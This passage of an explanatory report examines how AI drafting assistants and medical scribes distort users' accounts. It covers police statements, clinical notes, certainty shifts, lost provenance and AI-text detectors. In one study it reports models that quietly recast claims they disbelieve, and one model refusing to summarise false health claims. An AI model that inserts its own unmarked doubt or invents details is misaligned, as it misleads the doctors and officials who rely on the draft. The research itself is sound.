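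The statements differ in other ways that could matter in court:

| | Officer's statement | ADA's statement |
|---|---|---|
| When he took the tablets | Saturday 17 February 2024 | "On a particular Saturday night" |
| What set off the assault | The witness refused him more money | He was angry that the witness had locked a phone |
| What he did | Put his hands around the witness's neck but "didn't squeeze" | Attempted to strangle the witness |

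England and Wales have had a separate offence of strangulation since 2022, so "strangle" is close to a legal conclusion.

The evaluation does not include the interview itself, so readers can't tell which version of the phone incident is right. The officer's version isn't necessarily more reliable. One officer reported falling behind when people talk fast and possibly missing things, whereas ADA had the whole recording. A court could check the transcript, since the police have to disclose every version of it.

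ADA also changed how witnesses sounded. Its statements averaged 3.9 grammatical errors, against 8.8 in the officers' statements, but they used longer words and were harder to read. Software that classifies writing styles labelled ADA's text "academic prose" six times as often as the officers' text. One statement contained the word "insidious", which the officer knew nobody had said. Officers worried that a witness who speaks quite differently in court would seem less believable, even if the statement had the meaning right.

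A second version of ADA was ready for testing by March 2025, but no evaluation of it seems to have been published. News Minimalist's *Police pilot AI tool for victim statements faces criticism from rape survivor*, a summary of a Daily Mail report, described the trial as paused but due to resume soon for serious crimes. The force's use of AI came up in March 2026 at the Hertfordshire Police and Crime Commissioner's *Accountability and Performance Meeting* (2026), but the official note covered a Palantir data system and did not mention ADA.

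National policy has since become more cautious. In August 2026, *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (Police Professional, 2026) reported that forces in England and Wales had to pause some uses of generative AI, including for court statements. A month later, the Court of Appeal criticised an officer who had asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn a victim's interview into the "most impactful" statement possible (Dolan and Hill, *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*, 2026).

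### Errors in medical scribes' notes

The ADA evaluation shows what can go wrong but not how often. The best evidence on frequency is the audit by Fox and colleagues, who gave 142 consultations to three commercial scribes and got back 565 notes. Fifty-seven of the consultations were British recordings of real clinicians with actors as patients, 45 were American, and the researchers wrote the other 40. The account in this audit is the whole conversation, so the researchers could check every claim against a transcript.

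The researchers used language models to check the notes. Claude Opus 5 went through each note twelve times, eleven of them to look for one particular kind of error, and proposed 13,678 possible errors. It rated 5,898 of these important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were then each given the full note and transcript and told to reject any proposed error that they could reasonably defend. If they disagreed, a third model decided. This left 618 findings in 177 notes, or 31.3% of all notes. Many findings describe the same mistake as another finding, and the researchers estimate that there were about 265 distinct errors.

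The findings include most of the kinds of change in the chest-pain example:

| What went wrong | Findings | Example | Main kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medicines missing or wrong | 111 | The patient answered the allergy question, and the note has no answer | Omission |
| Made-up name or sex | 93 | An inaudible name became "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy | Invention |
| Working diagnosis missing | 53 | The clinician suggested gastroenteritis, and the note has only the advice that followed | Omission |
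| Relative times turned into dates | 44 | "Yesterday" became a calendar date | Inference from outside knowledge |
| Patient's report written up as an examination | 42 | A telephone consultation produced physical examination findings | Shift of attribution |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | A heart tracing that reception had yet to arrange appears as done that day | Invention |
| Advice that nobody gave in the consultation | 20 | The clinician asked whether an earlier doctor had explained the risks of aspirin, and the note has the advice as given that day | Shift of attribution |

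The telephone examinations resemble the chest-pain example most closely. A patient describes a rash, and the note lists it among the clinician's observations. The description may be accurate, but a later reader will think a clinician saw the rash. Another note listed a temperature the patient had taken at home among the clinic's own measurements, and recorded it as an impossible 13.7°C.

The scribes also made mistakes when speakers corrected themselves. One clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately switched to bracing the arm, but two of the scribes recorded the splint as treatment given. These findings come from a single consultation, so they don't show how common such mistakes are. An assistant could plausibly make the same mistake with a long, rambling account typed into a chat.

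The 31.3% figure depends a good deal on how strictly the notes were checked. The researchers had one of the models check 115 of the notes again by the standard of someone reading a note informally before signing it. It found something to correct in 96.5% of them, compared with 27.8% under the strict procedure. Two clinicians, one independent of the study, upheld 32 of the 33 findings they checked. They also thought all 13 of the rejected errors mixed in with those findings were genuine. Either the strict procedure misses many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree with whatever someone has flagged.

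The figure is higher because the scribes had no patient records, whereas in a real clinic the patient's name and sex would often be filled in already. Without the made-up identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. The made-up identities are still relevant to drafting assistants, which usually have no records either. When the recording left a gap, the scribes often filled it with something specific instead of marking it as unknown.

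Omissions made up 23.1% of the findings, compared with 54% to 86% of errors in earlier audits by human reviewers. An omission is harder to establish than a wrong dose, because someone has to decide what the note should have contained. Fox and colleagues suggest that differences in review standards could explain the gap, but their own lenient review raised the share only to 28.2%. The one earlier study that counted the same way found omissions in 18% of notes, close to the 15.4% that Fox and colleagues found.

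There is less evidence from real patients. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied 50,123 consultations at a large US hospital system in which doctors used a scribe called Abridge. The doctors left 467 written comments. The researchers removed 77 that had nothing to do with safety and grouped the other 390 by topic. Medication errors accounted for 18.5% of these, and confusion about who had said something or whose history it was accounted for 9.5%.

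Those are shares of complaints, so little can be inferred from them about how often errors happen. Of the 470 doctors, 415 never commented and one left 151 comments. Doctors may also correct mistakes without reporting them. In a separate survey of 279 doctors, most of whom used other scribes, some reported made-up diagnoses and examination findings, while others found the notes accurate and in need of little editing. Dai and colleagues treat all this as a sign that the problems exist in real clinics, but make no claim about their size.

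### When the user asks only for grammar corrections

A program that drafts police statements or clinical notes has to turn speech into a different kind of document, which gives it a lot of room to change things. The essay experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues included requests that should leave much less room, such as correcting the grammar.

The researchers compared revisions by three models, gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and claude-haiku, with the students' own revisions of the same essays. They measured changes in meaning with *embeddings*, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The students' revisions shifted the meaning of their essays slightly and in many different directions, while the models' revisions shifted it further and mostly in the same direction. The models' shifts were largest when the researchers asked for an essay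 to be completed or expanded, but they were still substantial when the researchers asked only for minimal edits or grammar corrections.

When told to make minimal edits, the models also cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%, while the students rarely changed the frequency of any part of speech by more than 5%. Pronouns matter in a personal account because readers rely on phrases like "I saw" and "he told me" to learn who observed what.

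The grammar correction that removed a student's "perhaps" also reversed the student's reasoning. The student thought that America wasn't ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". The model changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which is a reason to think that America *is* ready. The conclusion stayed roughly the same, so the new sentence contradicts itself. Claude-haiku made this correction, and it changed the essays less than the other two models did.

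That example is alarming, but the study doesn't show how often this happens. Embeddings reflect style and vocabulary as well as facts, and the researchers did not count how many essays had a claim changed. The expert comments in the prompts can't account for all the changes, because the models altered the essays' emotional tone even more without those comments.

The same researchers ran a trial in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use gpt-4o-mini. Among those who let the model write much of the text, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than in the group without a model. These heavy users felt their essays were less in their own voice, but were as satisfied with them as the other participants were. People who used the model mainly for information or advice wrote essays much like those of the group without one. Participants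 chose how much to use the model, so the heavy users may already have had weaker opinions. Their satisfaction still suggests that users may not object when a draft departs from what they would have written.

Assistants may be especially likely to add material to very short texts. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked several open models to improve arguments of different lengths. The models generally shortened longer essays but made very short ones about 40% longer, apparently by adding detail. Many accounts that people type into an assistant are only a few sentences long.

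### Whether newer models do better

None of these studies compares old and new models on the same accounts, so they can't directly show whether newer models do better. The essay models date from 2025 or earlier and were mostly the small, cheap versions in their families. Huber and Niklaus used even older open models, including one built on Llama 3.1. The Abridge comments run from June 2024 to October 2025. Fox and colleagues have the newest evidence. Their audit shows that invention was still a problem in products on sale in June and August 2026, though the makers did not disclose which versions were running.

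The differences between models suggest that assistants can be improved. In the essay experiment, claude-haiku changed much less than gpt-5-mini did with the same instructions. ADA's developer also removed many of ADA's inventions within a single version.

Inferences from outside knowledge may disappear more slowly than invented details such as a stocky man or a clear sky, which users notice and report. Users have little reason to complain about a plausible drug name like "furosemide", and none if it is correct. A more knowledgeable model will guess the drug correctly more often, but the doctor will find it no easier to see that the model guessed. Rerunning the essay experiment on current models would be an easy first test, because Abdulhai and colleagues have published their code.

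## Hedges and the degree of certainty

A *hedge* is a word or phrase that makes a claim sound less certain. In the chest-pain example, the account has "maybe" and "I think", and the draft has neither. With hedges added, the draft might read, "I possibly have exertional angina, possibly since March, and I stopped taking what was possibly furosemide." This version would mislead a doctor less, but the doctor still couldn't tell who is in doubt, or about what.

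### Three doubts behind one "possibly"

| Whose doubt | In the chest-pain example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's, about their own memory | Whether the tightness began in spring | A calendar, old messages, more thought |
| The model's, about what the account means | Whether "the water tablets" were furosemide | Asking the user, who can read the box |
| The field's, about the matter itself | Whether tightness on the stairs is angina | An examination and tests |

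The user knows which tablets they stopped, so "possibly furosemide" expresses only the model's uncertainty and makes the user sound confused about their own medicine. "Possibly angina" expresses a doubt that a cardiologist would share, because nobody can diagnose angina from three sentences. Some of that doubt can remain after testing, since a normal exercise test doesn't rule out coronary disease. "Possibly since March" mixes the user's doubt about the season with the model's guess at the month.

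In the account, "mostly" describes how often the tightness comes on in one place, though it resembles a hedge. If the tightness comes on mostly on the stairs, it sometimes comes on elsewhere, perhaps at rest, and doctors treat chest tightness at rest as more urgent. A draft that drops "mostly" along with the hedges omits the tightness that comes on elsewhere.

A reader cannot treat a model's "possibly" as a measure of how unsure the model is. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites several studies in which models' hedges did not reliably match their internal confidence.

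### Evidentials

English speakers can leave out how they know something. About a quarter of the world's languages, by the linguist Alexandra Aikhenvald's count, have *evidentials*, which are grammatical markers for the kind of evidence behind a statement. In some of these languages a speaker has to use one. Eastern Pomo, a language of northern California, has four verb endings for this purpose, and the chest-pain example has a claim for each:

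| Ending | How the speaker knows | Claim that would take it |
|---|---|---|
| -ink'e | Felt or otherwise sensed it, without seeing it | The chest feels tight |
| -ya | Has direct knowledge, usually from seeing it | The user stopped the tablets |
| -·le | Heard it from someone | The father had heart trouble, if the user only heard about it |
| -ine | Worked it out from signs | The tablets caused the dizziness |

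In the last row, the user felt dizzy and concluded that the tablets were to blame. This is the user's own inference, but it still counts as a user-supplied fact.

Evidentials, such as the verb endings in Eastern Pomo, show how a speaker knows something, but they don't provide for a second author who writes as "I". If an assistant drafted "I have had exertional angina" for a user, the sentence would be hard to translate into Eastern Pomo. The inferential ending would imply that the user had worked out the diagnosis. The hearsay ending would be closer, because the user got the diagnosis from the assistant, but a doctor would still not know whether the source was a chatbot or a cardiologist.

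Source and certainty are separate matters. A woman who says she was born at ten past four in the morning may be completely certain of it, although she only knows it from her mother. "Maybe since spring", by contrast, is a first-hand report that the speaker is unsure of. Words like "apparently" blur the difference because they can mean either that the speaker heard something from others or that the speaker doubts it. An assistant that changed "Dad had something with his heart" to "Dad may have had heart trouble" would wrongly add doubt, because the user was vague about the illness but expressed no doubt that there was one.

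### Measuring certainty distortion

*Certainty distortion* is a change in how sure a claim sounds after a rewrite that should have kept the meaning. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, give it a formula. Let c(x) be the certainty that a text x expresses, from 0 to 1, let xₒ be the original and let xₘ be the model's version. The change in certainty is

δ(xₒ, xₘ) = c(xₘ) − c(xₒ)

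and the certainty distortion over a dataset D is

CD(D) = E[ 1(δ(xₒ, xₘ) ≠ 0) ]

The term 1(…) equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all pairs in D. CD is therefore the share of rewrites in which the certainty changed by any amount. Changing "maybe since spring" to "since March" counts the same as changing "probably" to "very probably".

Nobody can read c(x), the degree of certainty, directly off a text. Older classifiers score each text alone, and their scores barely differ between firm statements. One gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it. Belem and colleagues instead had a language model, gpt-5.4-mini, compare the two texts side by side, without telling it which was the original. The model chose from five answers, ranging from one text being clearly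 more certain to the other being clearly more certain. It judged every pair twice, with the order swapped, and contradictory answers counted as a tie.

To check this judge, 129 people rated a total of 240 pairs of texts. They agreed only weakly with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The judge's answers correlated with the average human rating at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual, so the judge is a fair substitute for an average reader. A particular doctor may still see a change where the judge detects none. In a separate check, three of the researchers agreed well about sentences that models had altered to be more or less certain, but poorly about sentences meant to be equally certain. This suggests that the large shifts are real but the count of small ones is unreliable.

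The texts came from two datasets. SPICED supplied 397 scientific findings, which the models paraphrased or rewrote as if for *The New York Times*. MIMIC-CXR supplied 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they contained words such as "suggests", and the models paraphrased them or simplified them for a patient. The table shows the percentage of rewrites that changed the certainty:

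| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

News style partly explains the second column, since journalists also make findings sound more certain. But the same judge found a change in only 23.9% of the human-written news versions. Belem and colleagues suggest that X-ray sentences fared better because they describe one patient, about whom the model has no prior information. A user's account is similar in that respect, so the two right-hand columns are probably the better guide to drafting.

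Most of the models made texts more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made them less certain. However, gpt-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3 were roughly balanced on the scientific findings, and Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it on the X-ray sentences. Uncertain texts have more room to gain certainty than certain ones do, so the researchers also compared equal numbers of each. Among the X-ray sentences, the models made 25% to 30% of the uncertain ones more certain and fewer than 16% of the certain ones less certain.

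Repeated rewriting made this worse for medical text. Each model paraphrased its own output five times, and the share of X-ray sentences that Claude Haiku 4.5 had made more certain than the original rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. The share that had become less certain barely changed. For scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first round. A user's account goes through a similar process when they ask for a draft, then a shorter one, then a more formal one.

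Instructions in the prompt helped only partly. In a test on the scientific findings, the researchers told the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the same degree of certainty. With all three instructions, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. The instruction about certainty left increases and decreases in certainty roughly balanced, but four in ten rewrites still had the wrong certainty.

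Most of the five models are small, and all have now been superseded. The researchers also ran larger models on two of the tasks. On news rewriting, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 55.7% of cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 69.5%, both better than the smaller models from the same families. The full gpt-5.4, at 46.1%, did no better than gpt-5.4-nano, and it mostly erred in the other direction, making about 31% of the findings less certain and 15% more certain. On X-ray paraphrasing, the three larger models' rates were between 18.6% and 27.4%. There seem to be no published results yet for the flagship models that have replaced these three. Larger models have not solved the problem so far, but the bias towards certainty may not be a fixed feature of language models.

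Certainty changed less often when the models rewrote whole documents, in 15% to 25% of the claims from academic abstracts and 2% to 5% of the sentences from X-ray reports. Belem and colleagues have not checked the version of the judge used for whole documents against human readers.

### Clinical notes and spoken language

The results are worse for text that clinicians wrote for other clinicians. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) collected 1,200 hospital documents containing 9,184 phrases such as "possible pneumonia". They sorted the phrases into five levels of certainty: firm denials, "likely", "possible", "unclear", and conditions that the writer only wanted to check for. Three models, gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, then summarised the documents for another clinician or rewrote them for patients.

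When a condition survived into the new text, the models kept its level of certainty only 34% to 46% of the time. They stated it as definite in 38% to 45% of cases and added hedging in about 2%. Instructing the models to preserve uncertain statements raised the best result to 62.5% for summaries but only 47.7% for patient versions. When asked directly, Gemini 2.5 Flash put 78.4% of the phrases it saw at the right level, so misunderstanding the hedges does not fully explain the errors.

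These figures may overstate the damage, because Du and colleagues based their test on lists of cue words, and a model that expressed the same doubt in other words could have lost marks. *From 'May' to 'Is'* uses a judge that assesses meaning, and its closest comparable figure is the 25% to 30% of uncertain X-ray sentences that became firmer. So models of this generation plausibly make between a quarter and two fifths of hedged medical statements firmer.

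The hedges in a typical user's account are less formal and may be easier to lose. Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026), in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, had a model summarise 74 long Japanese medical videos. Conversational hedges, such as the Japanese for "maybe" and "I feel that", fell by about four fifths, while formal ones such as "it is considered that" became slightly more common. Words of certainty also became rarer, so the summaries weren't simply more assertive. They read more like explanatory articles, with a higher proportion of technical and institutional terms. The model was a small one from 2024, and summarising hours of talk removes more than rewriting three sentences does, but the hedges that disappeared were of the same kind as "maybe since spring" and "I think".

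### How a draft should hedge

The user's hedges belong in the draft because they are part of what the user reported. A doctor who reads "maybe since spring" learns when the trouble began and how well the user remembers it. The assistant can rephrase the hedge, as in "I think it started in spring, but I'm not certain", as long as the new wording expresses the same degree of doubt about the date.

When an assistant adds a hedge, the wording should show whose doubt it is. "I may have angina" reads as the patient's own suspicion, while "The AI assistant that helped me write this suggested angina as one possible cause" attributes the suggestion to the assistant. The same rule excludes "My father had a heart problem, but I don't know what kind," which looks honest but claims an ignorance that the user's account never mentions. The user may know what kind and have typed "something" to save time.

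Models also hedge claims they disbelieve. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked 22 model versions to summarise pairs of documents that were identical except for one central claim, which the model would accept in one document and reject in the other. Every version reported claims it rejected less faithfully than claims it accepted, by 4 to 32 percentage points when simply asked for a summary. Some summaries changed "confirmed" to "claims" or "alleges" without showing that the doubt was the model's. Some models reversed the claim, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 often refused to summarise false health claims and similar material, and a user would at least notice a refusal.

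Belem and colleagues found almost no link between a model's beliefs about a scientific finding and the direction in which the model distorted it, so disbelief probably matters mainly when a claim directly contradicts what the model has learned. In the chest-pain example, a model that treated the tablets as an unlikely cause might write "I felt that the tablets were making me dizzy", and the doctor would attribute the hesitation to the patient.

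Stating whose doubt a hedge expresses may also help keep the hedge in when the text is rewritten, for instance when a clinic's software summarises incoming messages. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, wrote 60 claims in two forms, one with the doubt in a bracketed aside and one with separate labelled lines for the claim, its source and its certainty. Claude models then compressed them severely, along with other notes. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the doubt in 30.3% of the labelled versions and 14.4% of the bracketed ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 56.1% and 40.8%. Making the aside longer did not help. Kwon compares the labelled lines to obligatory evidentials, since a slot that a writer has to fill is harder to cut than an optional word. The experiment doesn't show whether naming the source helped apart from the labels, and Haiku dropped most of the doubts in both forms.

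A blanket disclaimer, such as "An AI helped write this and some details may be wrong", fails for a different reason. Suppose the doctor knows that patients' direct reports are right 95% of the time and an assistant's inferences 50% of the time. The chest-pain draft has two user-supplied facts and five inferences, and the disclaimer doesn't show which are which. The best the doctor can do with the disclaimer alone is to give every claim the average:

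(2 × 0.95 + 5 × 0.50) / 7 ≈ 0.63

The doctor then trusts "I stopped the tablets" far too little and "since March" too much. In practice the doctor would use medical knowledge to guess which claims are suspect, but the disclaimer doesn't help with that. Hedges on particular claims would let the doctor apply the right figure, 95% or 50%, to each claim.

### Whether hedges weaken the user's case

Someone who wants a refund or an urgent appointment may prefer a draft with no hedges, and some evidence supports this preference. Shin and colleagues found that polished complaints won relief more often. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), three models reviewed 504 research papers in several wordings, and adding hedges to a confident version lowered the scores from all three. But adding confident words to a hedged version lowered them too, so more confidence was not always better.

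Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, found an effect in the other direction when eleven open models judged whether a table or figure supported a claim. Cautious rewording raised the probability of a "yes" by about 2 to 6 percentage points for supported claims and 2 to 9 points for refuted ones. A weaker claim needs less evidence, which could justify some increase, but the rewrites were supposed to keep the meaning, and with most of the models the probability rose at least as much for refuted claims as for supported ones.

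The readers in both experiments were models. Doctors seem comfortable with hedges, at least in their own notes. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 62,811 sections of AI-drafted clinical notes with the versions that clinicians signed. Where clinicians reworded a passage, they introduced hedges in 4,803 sections and removed them all in 3,135. The most common swap was from "likely" to "possibly". Some of this may be legal self-protection, and most sections had no hedges in the reworded parts either before or after. Still, doctors who hedge their own records this way are unlikely to hold "maybe since spring" against a patient. There is no comparable evidence on judges or complaint handlers, who may be less forgiving.

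A better reply to the objection is that a draft confined to the user's account needs few hedges. "I stopped the water tablets because they made me dizzy" is firm and is the user's own claim. Most of the awkward "possibly"s come from inferences that the draft could leave out. Stating an inference too firmly is also risky. If the letter says "since March" and an insurer finds a February message in which the user already complained about the stairs, the date looks false, and the insurer may doubt the rest of the letter.

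Some people hedge out of politeness or habit. A customer who types "I think I was overcharged by £40" with the bank statement in front of them isn't in doubt, and the "I think" could weaken their complaint. The assistant can't tell from the words alone whether the customer is unsure, so it should point out the hedge and let them decide whether to delete it.

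## Whether an expert can tell from the finished text

Even a doctor who knows that assistants guess may not be able to spot the guesses from a draft's wording. Few patients would come up with "orthostatic hypotension" on their own, so the phrase in the chest-pain draft suggests that the patient had help. That help could have come from a model, or from a clinic that measured the fall in blood pressure and used the term in its letter to the patient.

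### Two patients, one sentence

Drafting turns accounts into drafts. Write f for the assistant and a for an account, so that the draft is f(a). An expert reader who has only the draft applies some rule g to it, which could be thirty years of clinical experience or a piece of software. If two accounts lead to the same draft, the rule gives the same answer for both:

f(a₁) = f(a₂) ⟹ g(f(a₁)) = g(f(a₂))

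A more skilled reader has a better g, but no g can use a difference that the draft doesn't contain.

Suppose two patients write to the same doctor with an assistant's help. A cardiologist has told one of them that he has angina, and he types that. The other types only that his chest feels tight on the stairs. Both drafts say "I have angina." Suppose also that 90% of patients with a cardiologist's diagnosis have angina, that 30% of those who report tightness do, and that the doctor gets equal numbers of each. All these figures are invented. The doctor's best estimate for either patient is then

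0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6

| | Diagnosed patient | Undiagnosed patient |
|---|---|---|
| What the draft says | "I have angina" | "I have angina" |
| Chance of angina, given the account | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Doctor's estimate from the draft | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Error | 0.3 too low | 0.3 too high |
| Doctor's estimate if the draft shows the source | 0.9 | 0.3 |

A doctor who starts angina medicine whenever the chance of angina is above 0.5 will give it to both patients, including the one who probably doesn't need it. A doctor whose threshold is 0.8 will give it to neither, so the diagnosed patient won't get the medicine.

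The doctor is unlikely to learn this from experience. Six in ten patients who send the sentence "I have angina" do have it, as the doctor expects, so the estimate looks well calibrated. The loss shows up only in a measure calculated from individual patients' results, such as the average squared difference between the estimate and the truth (1 for angina, 0 for none). That average is 0.24 when the doctor has only the sentence and 0.15 when the doctor also knows the source.

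The diagnosed patient also loses out as more people let assistants guess. If three quarters of the drafts that say "I have angina" came from patients who had reported only tightness, the doctor's estimate that any one of these patients has angina would fall to 0.45, even though the cardiologist's diagnosis is as good as before. A provenance mark would restore the separate estimates for diagnosed and undiagnosed patients. It could be as simple as including "a cardiologist told me" in the diagnosed patient's draft and omitting it from the other, provided the assistant never adds those words on its own.

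### When the drafts differ a little

Most drafts are longer than one sentence, and the rest of the text may contain clues. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, sets out a standard result from decision theory that shows how far clues can help. He applies it to telling human text from AI text, but it works equally well for telling apart two sources of a claim. Let P(d) be the probability that a diagnosed patient's account leads to the draft d, and Q(d) the probability that an undiagnosed patient's account does. The *total variation distance* between them is

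TV = ½ Σ |P(d) − Q(d)|

where the sum runs over all possible drafts. It is 0 if both kinds of patient get the same drafts equally often, and 1 if they never get the same draft. With equal numbers of each kind, the lowest error rate that any reader can achieve in naming the source is

½ (1 − TV)

TV therefore measures how well the two sources can be told apart for a single claim. Suppose 40% of the diagnosed patients' drafts also mention an exercise test, and all the other drafts contain only the bare sentence. TV is then 0.4, and even a perfect reader names the wrong source 30% of the time. The doctor can be sure about the drafts that mention a test. For the bare ones, the estimated probability that the patient was diagnosed drops to about 0.53, so a diagnosed patient whose draft happened to leave out the test is worse off than before. If the assistant sometimes invented a test for an undiagnosed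 patient, the mention of a test would also become weaker evidence of a diagnosis.

Schnell stresses that this limit depends on what the reader can observe. The interrogator in Alan Turing's imitation game could ask another question, but a reader who questions a finished text only gets the same words back, as Socrates complains in Plato's *Phaedrus*. A doctor can phone the patient to ask who diagnosed the angina, or look for the cardiologist's letter in the record, and a barrister can ask in cross-examination. A caseworker who decides a complaint from the documents alone may be unable to make such checks.

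### What MEZZO measured

Real drafts are rarely identical word for word, so it matters how similar they become. Chen and Chen measured this for tone with a set of tests called MEZZO. They use *shift* for the part of a loss that an experienced reader can correct for, and *collapse* for the part that no reader can undo. The example of the two patients above is an extreme case of collapse.

The messages were tweets, online comments, requests and reactions to news stories, which people had already rated for tone. Four small open-weight models polished them, with the instruction "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning." Another model, trained on unpolished messages, then estimated the tone of each message before and after. *Retention* is how well its estimates for the polished messages matched the human ratings, as a percentage of how well they had matched for the originals:

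| | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens changed | 10% | 13% | 25% | 36% |
| Toxicity | 94% | 90% | 76% | 42% |
| Politeness | 97% | 95% | 90% | 67% |
| Distress | 101% | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Emotion intensity | 98% | 99% | 95% | 93% |
| Empathy | 105% | 107% | 108% | 95% |
| Irony | 101% | 101% | 100% | 101% |
| Sentiment | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Topic | 99% | 99% | 99% | 98% |

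Human raters gave one pair of comments toxicity ratings of 0.17 and 0.89. After Llama polished the comments, the reading model scored them 0.04 and 0.01, so the originally more toxic comment received the lower score.

Llama's polishing cut the correlation between the toxicity estimates and the human ratings from 0.83 to 0.35. When Chen and Chen retrained the reading model on polished messages, the correlation rose only to 0.53, a recovery of 39% of the loss. Retraining recovered 54% of the loss for politeness and none for distress and emotion intensity, where the loss was smaller. Warning a general-purpose language model that the text had been polished recovered only 6% of the toxicity loss.

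The instruction mattered as much as the model. Llama kept 98% of the toxicity signal when asked to fix only grammar, spelling and punctuation, but only 28% when asked to make the text sound more professional. People writing to a doctor or a court are likely to want the professional version.

These results don't measure whether facts or their sources survive. High retention for topic doesn't show that they do, because a message in which a tight chest has become angina is still about health. The percentages also come from small models, and the 39% is what one kind of reader managed, so a better reader might recover more. The same method could still be used here, by training a reader on many drafts for which the user's account is known and measuring how often it identifies the source of a claim. The weak effect of the warning is also relevant, since a doctor who hears only that "an AI helped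 with this" is in much the same position as a reader given that warning.

### Why AI-text detectors don't answer the question

Software that detects AI-written text has become much more accurate. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61.3% of a set of English essays by non-native speakers. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested current systems on 9,687 English texts written by people. The commercial detector Pangram 4.1 flagged none of them, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model, flagged one. Each caught 97% of the entirely AI-written texts.

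Even a perfect detector would not help with the two patients, because an assistant wrote both drafts and the detector would flag both. Detection usually tests a whole passage. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines it as a choice between two hypotheses, that a person wrote the passage or that a language model did, and neither concerns what a cardiologist said.

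A detector can also flag writing by people who supplied all the facts themselves. In *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) report that Pangram 4 flagged 54.6% of student essays in which a model had made only minor corrections. They also asked people to write 50 stories from scratch, following outlines of stories that a model had invented, and Pangram flagged 8% of those. The user who reads "exertional angina" in a chat and then writes to the doctor unaided would probably avoid a flag too.

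IdeaLens, the detector that Rajendhran and colleagues built, gets closer to what the doctor wants to know. It uses an outline of what a document says to separate the origin of the ideas from the origin of the wording. It flagged 0.5% of the lightly corrected essays and 68% of the stories that followed a model's outline. Desai and colleagues found that the best general-purpose models now do better. On a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 identified who had the ideas with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 86.3% for IdeaLens.

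These tools still give a verdict, or an estimated share of AI ideas, for the whole document. Five of the seven claims in the chest-pain draft are model inferences, so a perfect estimate would be about 71%, but the doctor wouldn't know which five. The draft is also only 20 words long, while IdeaLens was trained on documents of at least 500 words and performs worse on shorter ones.

The general-purpose models quote the passages that led to their verdicts, but Desai and colleagues scored the verdicts and did not check whether each quoted passage came from a model. The clues the models used could also mislead in a case like the chest-pain example. The models treated precise factual and technical detail as a sign of human ideas, and hedged statements as a sign of AI prose. In that example, the assistant added the precise details, "March" and "furosemide", and the user wrote the hedges.

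### What happens when others read the note

A doctor may copy "exertional angina" from the message into the patient's record, where other people and programs will read it. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) studied a milder version of this problem, in which the later readers were language models. They used the records of 300 US hospital admissions. A model reworded a passage in a record and then added a diagnosis that the record didn't contain, always as an open possibility. The researchers call an unsupported possibility like this a *diagnostic overcall*. Another model summarised the hospital stay twice, with and without the added diagnosis, and the researchers counted how often the diagnosis appeared only in the summary of the altered record.

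The main reading model, Gemma-4-26B, carried over into its summaries 24.6% of the added diagnoses that often accompany the patient's main illness and 16.1% of those that rarely do, although the difference could be due to chance. For five other models, the rates ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. The two models whose summaries of the original records scored highest for accuracy also carried over the most added diagnoses. One likely reason is that the models were instructed to write only from the notes, and a model that follows that instruction well will repeat an added diagnosis along with everything else. Scores for the overall quality of the summaries barely changed, so a hospital that monitored only those scores would have missed the errors.

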